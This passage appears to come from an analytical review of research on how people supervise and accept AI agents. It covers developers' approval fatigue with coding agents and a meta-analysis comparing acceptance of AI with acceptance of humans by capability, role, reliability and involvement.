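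Researchers outside the company have also found that users approve agents' actions without much scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. That figure would include developers who sensibly skip the check only for harmless actions, such as file searches. But developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or other worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who did not, so ignorance of the risks does not explain this well.

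Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They were most comfortable giving agents limited, low-risk access, and more reluctant to let them handle sensitive data, take destructive actions or do anything outside the task. How carefully they checked an action depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may come from fatigue. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

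People who review an agent's finished code can also become less careful over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code that AI agents submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, and the agents' submissions had not become smaller. Yu and colleagues attribute the change mainly to habit under a growing workload. Reviewers may also have learned which submissions they could safely approve quickly, which would justify writing fewer comments.

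### What people say and what they do

The surveys and the usage records seem to conflict. Students strongly wanted an agent to ask before it acted, while experienced programmers often turned off permission requests or approved nearly all of them.

The tasks explain part of the difference. Developers can test code before releasing it and can usually restore an earlier version. Across a wider set of agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. The students did not much mind an agent searching files or comparing job offers without asking, but they objected to an email that had already been sent. Programmers who let an agent edit files may feel the same way about an agent that writes to their clients.

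An approval request in a survey also takes no effort to handle. The students had one email to approve, and reading it would have taken a minute. A programmer may face dozens of requests in an afternoon, each interrupting other work. Someone can sincerely want to approve important actions and still stop reading the requests by the fiftieth. Their behavior then reflects how often the agent asks as much as what they want.

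Experience may also matter. The students were new to agents, while the programmers had seen many actions turn out well. In the survey of everyday tasks, people who had already used AI for a task wanted to automate more of it. But people who like automation are more likely to have tried it, a weakness this finding shares with the usage records.

Developers want more than greater reliability from agents. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for clear limits, visible actions or a way to undo them. In that survey, autonomy varied more between developers than between activities. Wheeler and colleagues found large differences between tasks, but they compared travel with mental health, which differ more than writing code and testing it do.

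All this evidence comes from people who are unusually comfortable with AI. About 88% of respondents in the survey of everyday tasks considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, the students were studying computer science, and most users of coding agents work with software. People in other occupations might keep approving actions for longer, especially where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it.

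Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusions because it sells the agent, and customers who let it run for hours use more of the product. The counts of approvals and settings are probably sound, and the independent surveys support the finding that people often approve actions without looking closely. The company's interpretation needs more caution, particularly where it treats interruptions as a sign of active monitoring and high approval rates as a sign that manual review does little.

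Anthropic published the approval rates for single actions and plans when it announced that Claude Code would stop asking for approval of each action by default. The change applied to new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions from 14 August 2026. Before then, users had to choose to let the agent run without manual approval, so the share of sessions run that way gave some indication of what they wanted. A similar count made now would include everyone who hadn't changed the default setting.

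## The four dimensions compared in one meta-analysis

Li and colleagues used 136 studies with 119,358 participants to estimate the effects of role, failure rate, perceived capability and human involvement together. Usage records from coding agents cover one kind of software, and most experiments vary only one or two features of an algorithm, so neither can show how much the four matter relative to one another.

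The meta-analysis started with 2,488 articles and kept 61. Each study was an experiment, or close to one, that compared people's acceptance of an AI with their acceptance of a human. The studies yielded 287 effect sizes, expressed as Cohen's d, with negative values where people accepted the human more.

The average effect was −0.150 (95% confidence interval −0.220 to −0.080). If individual answers follow a bell curve, the average response to an AI was less favorable than about 56% of responses to a human. But the results ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, and a quarter of them were above 0.26. Sampling error explains only about 7% of the variation, so most of it comes from real differences between the studies.

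### How the coefficients work

Researchers use meta-regression to find which features of studies go with larger or smaller effects. It works like an ordinary regression, except that each data point is an effect size instead of one person's answer, and more precise effect sizes count for more. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, explains in its handbook that a coefficient describes how the effect changes with a one-unit increase in a feature. For a feature coded 0 or 1, the coefficient is the average difference between effects coded 1 and otherwise similar effects coded 0.

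Li and colleagues coded the four features like this:

| Feature | Coded 1 | Coded 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | People perceive the AI as more capable than humans at the task (21 effects) | It is not more capable, or the study does not specify (266) |
| Role | The AI acts with little or no human intervention (153) | The AI gives advice that people can ignore (134) |
| Reliability | The AI's results have little error (78) | They have a lot of error (209) |
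| Involvement | Users are highly involved (44) | Users are barely involved (243) |

Two people independently coded the first 54 effects and resolved their disagreements, and one of them coded the rest.

The full model contains 22 features. Nine describe the AI, and the others describe the task, the participants and the study's methods. In simplified form:

d = constant + 0.475 × capability − 0.335 × autonomous role − 0.078 × reliability + 0.048 × involvement + other features + unexplained variation

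The next table compares these coefficients with those from simpler models. The intervals in the last column follow from the published standard errors.

| Feature | On its own | With the other AI features | Full model | 95% interval, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.260 | 0.306 | 0.475 | 0.23 to 0.72 |
| Autonomous role | −0.171 | −0.216 | −0.335 | −0.46 to −0.21 |
| Reliability | 0.052 | −0.041 | −0.078 | −0.22 to 0.07 |
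| High involvement | −0.087 | −0.040 | 0.048 | −0.13 to 0.23 |

Capability and role had clear effects in all three models, and their coefficients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. The coefficients for reliability (p = 0.283 in the full model) and involvement (p = 0.596) changed sign between models and were not statistically significant in any of them.

Most of the increase in the capability estimate came from adding the task, participants and methods to the model. This would happen if studies of very capable AI more often measured behavior or involved moral decisions, since both were associated with lower acceptance. The estimate is based on only 21 effects, so its size is uncertain, but it stayed positive when Li and colleagues tried other versions of the model.

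### From deciding to advising

Suppose a study compares a human manager with a program that moves people's savings by itself. On a seven-point scale with a pooled standard deviation of 1.5, the program averages 3.8 and the manager 4.4, so d is −0.6/1.5 = −0.40. For an otherwise similar study of a program that only advises, the model predicts a d of −0.40 + 0.335 = −0.065. If the manager's average were still 4.4, the program's would be about 4.3, half a point higher than before.

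Li and colleagues describe this difference by writing that advisory AI is "9.36% more likely to be accepted". They calculated the chance that a random score from one group would be higher than a random score from another group whose average is 0.335 standard deviations lower. That chance is 59.4%, or 9.4 points more than the 50% expected if the groups were the same, so the figure does not mean that 9.36% more people would accept the AI.

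The meta-analysis also recommends that firms introduce AI products as advisers. But the coefficient describes differences between studies, so it cannot predict what would happen if a company changed one product's role. Nobody randomly assigned the studies to use an autonomous or an advisory AI, even if researchers randomly assigned participants to conditions within each study. Cochrane treats such comparisons between groups of studies as observational for this reason.

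The full model adjusts for whether a task involves moral judgment, private data or effects on other people, but not for physical danger to the user. Studies of driverless cars, for example, usually describe an autonomous AI, and people may resist it because a crash could kill them rather than because it is autonomous. The model also leaves out the expertise of the human alternative, which seems to matter. The meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues covers many of the same questions, and its published output, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives an average d of −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 when the human was not.

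The same output supports the finding on role. The average was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. The 0.23 difference is also observational, and the two teams may have separated extensive from limited autonomy differently. Zehnle and colleagues put 80% of their effects in the more autonomous group, compared with 53% for Li and colleagues.

The evidence from randomized experiments is less clear. In the investing and dating experiments, people disliked losing the final say to a human expert about as much as losing it to an algorithm. If the human's role had always matched the AI's in the pooled studies, a coefficient of −0.335 would mean that people mind more when an AI decides than when a human does. But Li and colleagues coded only the AI's role. Where a study compared an autonomous AI with a human who just advised, the result would also include people's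 general dislike of losing control.

The estimate may also differ between consumers and professionals. Li and colleagues found that the AI's role and capability affected acceptance more in consumer tasks than in professional ones. They suggest this is because consumers' data is more personal. Professionals may also have less choice about the systems they use, so a system's features would influence them less.

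### Why low error did not raise acceptance

Li and colleagues did not expect a clear result for reliability. A low error rate makes an AI more predictable and useful, but they argue that it can also lead people to think its remaining errors are systematic. People may see human errors as random and therefore think a human could be nearly perfect.

A simpler explanation is that the effect sizes measure the difference between a machine and a human, so a feature that helps both equally has no effect on them. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Automated Versus Human Agents* with the example of a name, which may make customers like a chatbot more but does the same for a human employee.

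Accuracy can work the same way. If a study tells patients that a doctor and an AI are both right in 90% of cases, the AI counts as reliable but not as more capable. Patients might accept both more readily than they would at 60%, while the gap in acceptance between the doctor and the AI stayed the same. The coefficient for reliability would then be zero even though patients cared about errors.

Reliability also overlaps with capability, because one accuracy figure can qualify a study for both codes. The model then has to split any shared effect between them. The coefficient for reliability fell from 0.052 to −0.041 when the other AI features entered the model, as one would expect if part of the effect was now attributed to capability, although the change (0.093) is only slightly larger than the standard errors of the two estimates (0.075 and 0.078). The features were still distinct enough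 to separate statistically. According to Li and colleagues' checks, overlap among them made no standard error more than about 1.7 times as large as it would be without overlap.

The coding is also a problem, because an AI that fails in 1% of cases and one that fails in 10% could both count as reliable, and studies that never mention errors have no separate code. Such studies may be common, since Zehnle and colleagues gave no performance rating to 275 of their 440 effects (62.5%).

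The reliability code also cannot capture the main result of the seen-error experiments. The model was equally accurate whether or not participants had watched it perform, so the drop in acceptance from seeing its errors would not contribute to the estimated effect of reliability.

In the cases where Zehnle and colleagues could rate performance, people responded less negatively to AI when it performed better relative to a human. Their average response was −0.53 when AI performed worse than a human, −0.23 when it performed equally well and −0.11 when it performed better. The last figure is not reliably different from zero, so a performance advantage removed most of the aversion but did not produce a clear preference for AI. This fits the Capability–Personalization Framework in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, in which capability alone is not enough for people to prefer AI.

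These results suggest that people judge an algorithm's errors largely by comparison with a human's. They do not rule out Dietvorst's idea that people also expect an algorithm to meet a fixed standard. If people do, low error should help an AI even when the human is equally accurate, but only if the error is low enough to meet that standard. A code of 0 or 1 does not show what that standard is.

### How a strong effect can become zero

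Only 44 effects came from studies with high involvement, so Li and colleagues may have missed a small difference, but they would probably have detected a large one. With a standard error of 0.091, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.25. For reliability, they had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.20.

In the adjustable-forecast experiments, involvement had a much larger effect. One of them shows how such an effect can disappear in a meta-analysis, because participants could use forecasts from either a model or another person. Percentages convert to d with a standard formula:

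d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

where the odds are the share who used the forecasts divided by the share who did not, and the odds ratio compares the odds in two groups.

| | Could not adjust | Could adjust | Effect of adjustment (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the model's forecasts | 46% | 69% | 0.53 |
| Used the other person's forecasts | 21% | 41% | 0.53 |
| Preference for the model over the person (d) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

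Adjustment helped both sources equally, so it doesn't change the bottom row, from which a meta-analysis comparing AI with humans would take its effect sizes. The top row is the relevant one for a company that wants its staff to use a model.

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that involvement is a burden when people see an AI as a tool, because they use tools to save effort. Few people would choose a robot vacuum cleaner that needs a map and a schedule over one that finds its own way. When people see an AI as an agent, involvement resembles a conversation and gives them a sense of control. Some of the 44 effects could therefore be positive and others negative, and they could cancel each other out.

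This argument is plausible, but Li and colleagues did not code whether participants saw the AI as a tool or an agent, and because the argument allows for effects in both directions, almost any average would fit it. An experiment could test it by describing the same system as a tool to some people and as an agent to others, then varying how much work they had to do. The argument would be right if extra involvement lowered acceptance in the first group and raised it in the second.

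Li and colleagues' definition of involvement also combines activities that people may feel differently about, from supplying data to adjusting how the system operates. Typing a list of symptoms into a diagnostic program is a chore that gives the patient no say in the diagnosis, whereas changing a forecast by 2 percentiles takes little work and gives the user some control. Even two kinds of influence over a model differed in the forecasting experiments, where choosing the training algorithm reduced aversion but changing the inputs did not.

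Overlap with the AI's role is a less convincing explanation for the null result. Studies with high involvement should more often have an advisory AI, which people accept more. Involvement should therefore appear to increase acceptance when tested alone, and its coefficient should fall somewhat once the model adjusts for role. Instead, the coefficient rose slightly, from −0.087 to −0.040 and then to 0.048. These changes are too small to be strong evidence, but they don't suggest that the overlap masked a benefit of involvement or led the model to attribute one to role.

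### Behavior and incentives

Li and colleagues found clearly lower acceptance in behavior than in attitudes only after adjusting for other features of the studies. The unadjusted averages were close, at −0.174 for behavior and −0.122 for attitudes.

Two other meta-analyses do not show this pattern. Zehnle and colleagues found that effects were 0.09 less negative in studies with a behavioral outcome, a difference that chance could explain. Gelbrich and colleagues analyzed 943 effect sizes from marketing. They found that customers tended to view robots, chatbots and algorithms less favorably than human staff but chose or bought from them about as readily.

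Li and colleagues counted intentions to use an AI as behavior and coded 56% of their effects as behavioral. Gelbrich and colleagues counted intentions separately from actual behavior. So if someone says they would avoid a chatbot, that could count as behavioral evidence of aversion in the first meta-analysis but not in the second. Gelbrich and colleagues' result is therefore the better guide to what customers do, at least in marketing.

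The evidence on incentives is also mixed. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.36 higher in studies with extra incentives, with a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.56. Zehnle and colleagues found a difference of only 0.07, with a standard error of 0.11, but they did not adjust it for other features of the studies. The two intervals overlap, so money may well increase acceptance, though perhaps by less than 0.36.

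### Acceptance over time

In Li and colleagues' full model, acceptance rose by 0.020 with each later year of publication (p = 0.027). At that rate, an average of −0.150 would reach zero in seven and a half years, but based on the 95% interval for the yearly change, it could take anywhere from about four years to several decades.

*Not all AI is created equal* reports a somewhat stronger average preference for humans (−0.21) and finds that this preference has weakened. The detailed output, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives averages by publication date and kind of response. One kind, judgments, includes ratings of an AI's competence or performance.

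| Published | Number of effects | All responses | Judgments | Feelings | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | 29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | – |
| 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | 300 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

The overall average changed little until 2020 and then rose sharply, so a constant yearly increase may describe the trend poorly. The early figures are also uncertain, because only 43 of the 440 effects date from before 2015.

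An article from the business school Esade, also called *Not all AI is created equal*, reports that resistance has fallen especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The averages in the table cannot confirm that date because they combine all the studies published from 2020 to 2023, and researchers must have run many of those experiments before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The later studies may also have covered different tasks or compared AI with less expert humans, which would change the average even if people's opinions had stayed the same.

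Individual results vary widely, even in the recent period. For studies from all years, Zehnle and colleagues give a 95% prediction interval of −1.20 to 0.78, which means the true effect in a similar new study would probably fall in that range. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favor AI.

The judgments in the table are the closest of these measures to perceived capability. By 2020–2023 people rated AI about as highly as humans on average, but their behavior still favored humans. Based on Li and colleagues' coefficient for capability, acceptance should rise as these judgments improve. Behavior moved in that direction, from −0.32 to −0.19, but the earlier figure has a standard error of 0.16, so the change could be due to chance.
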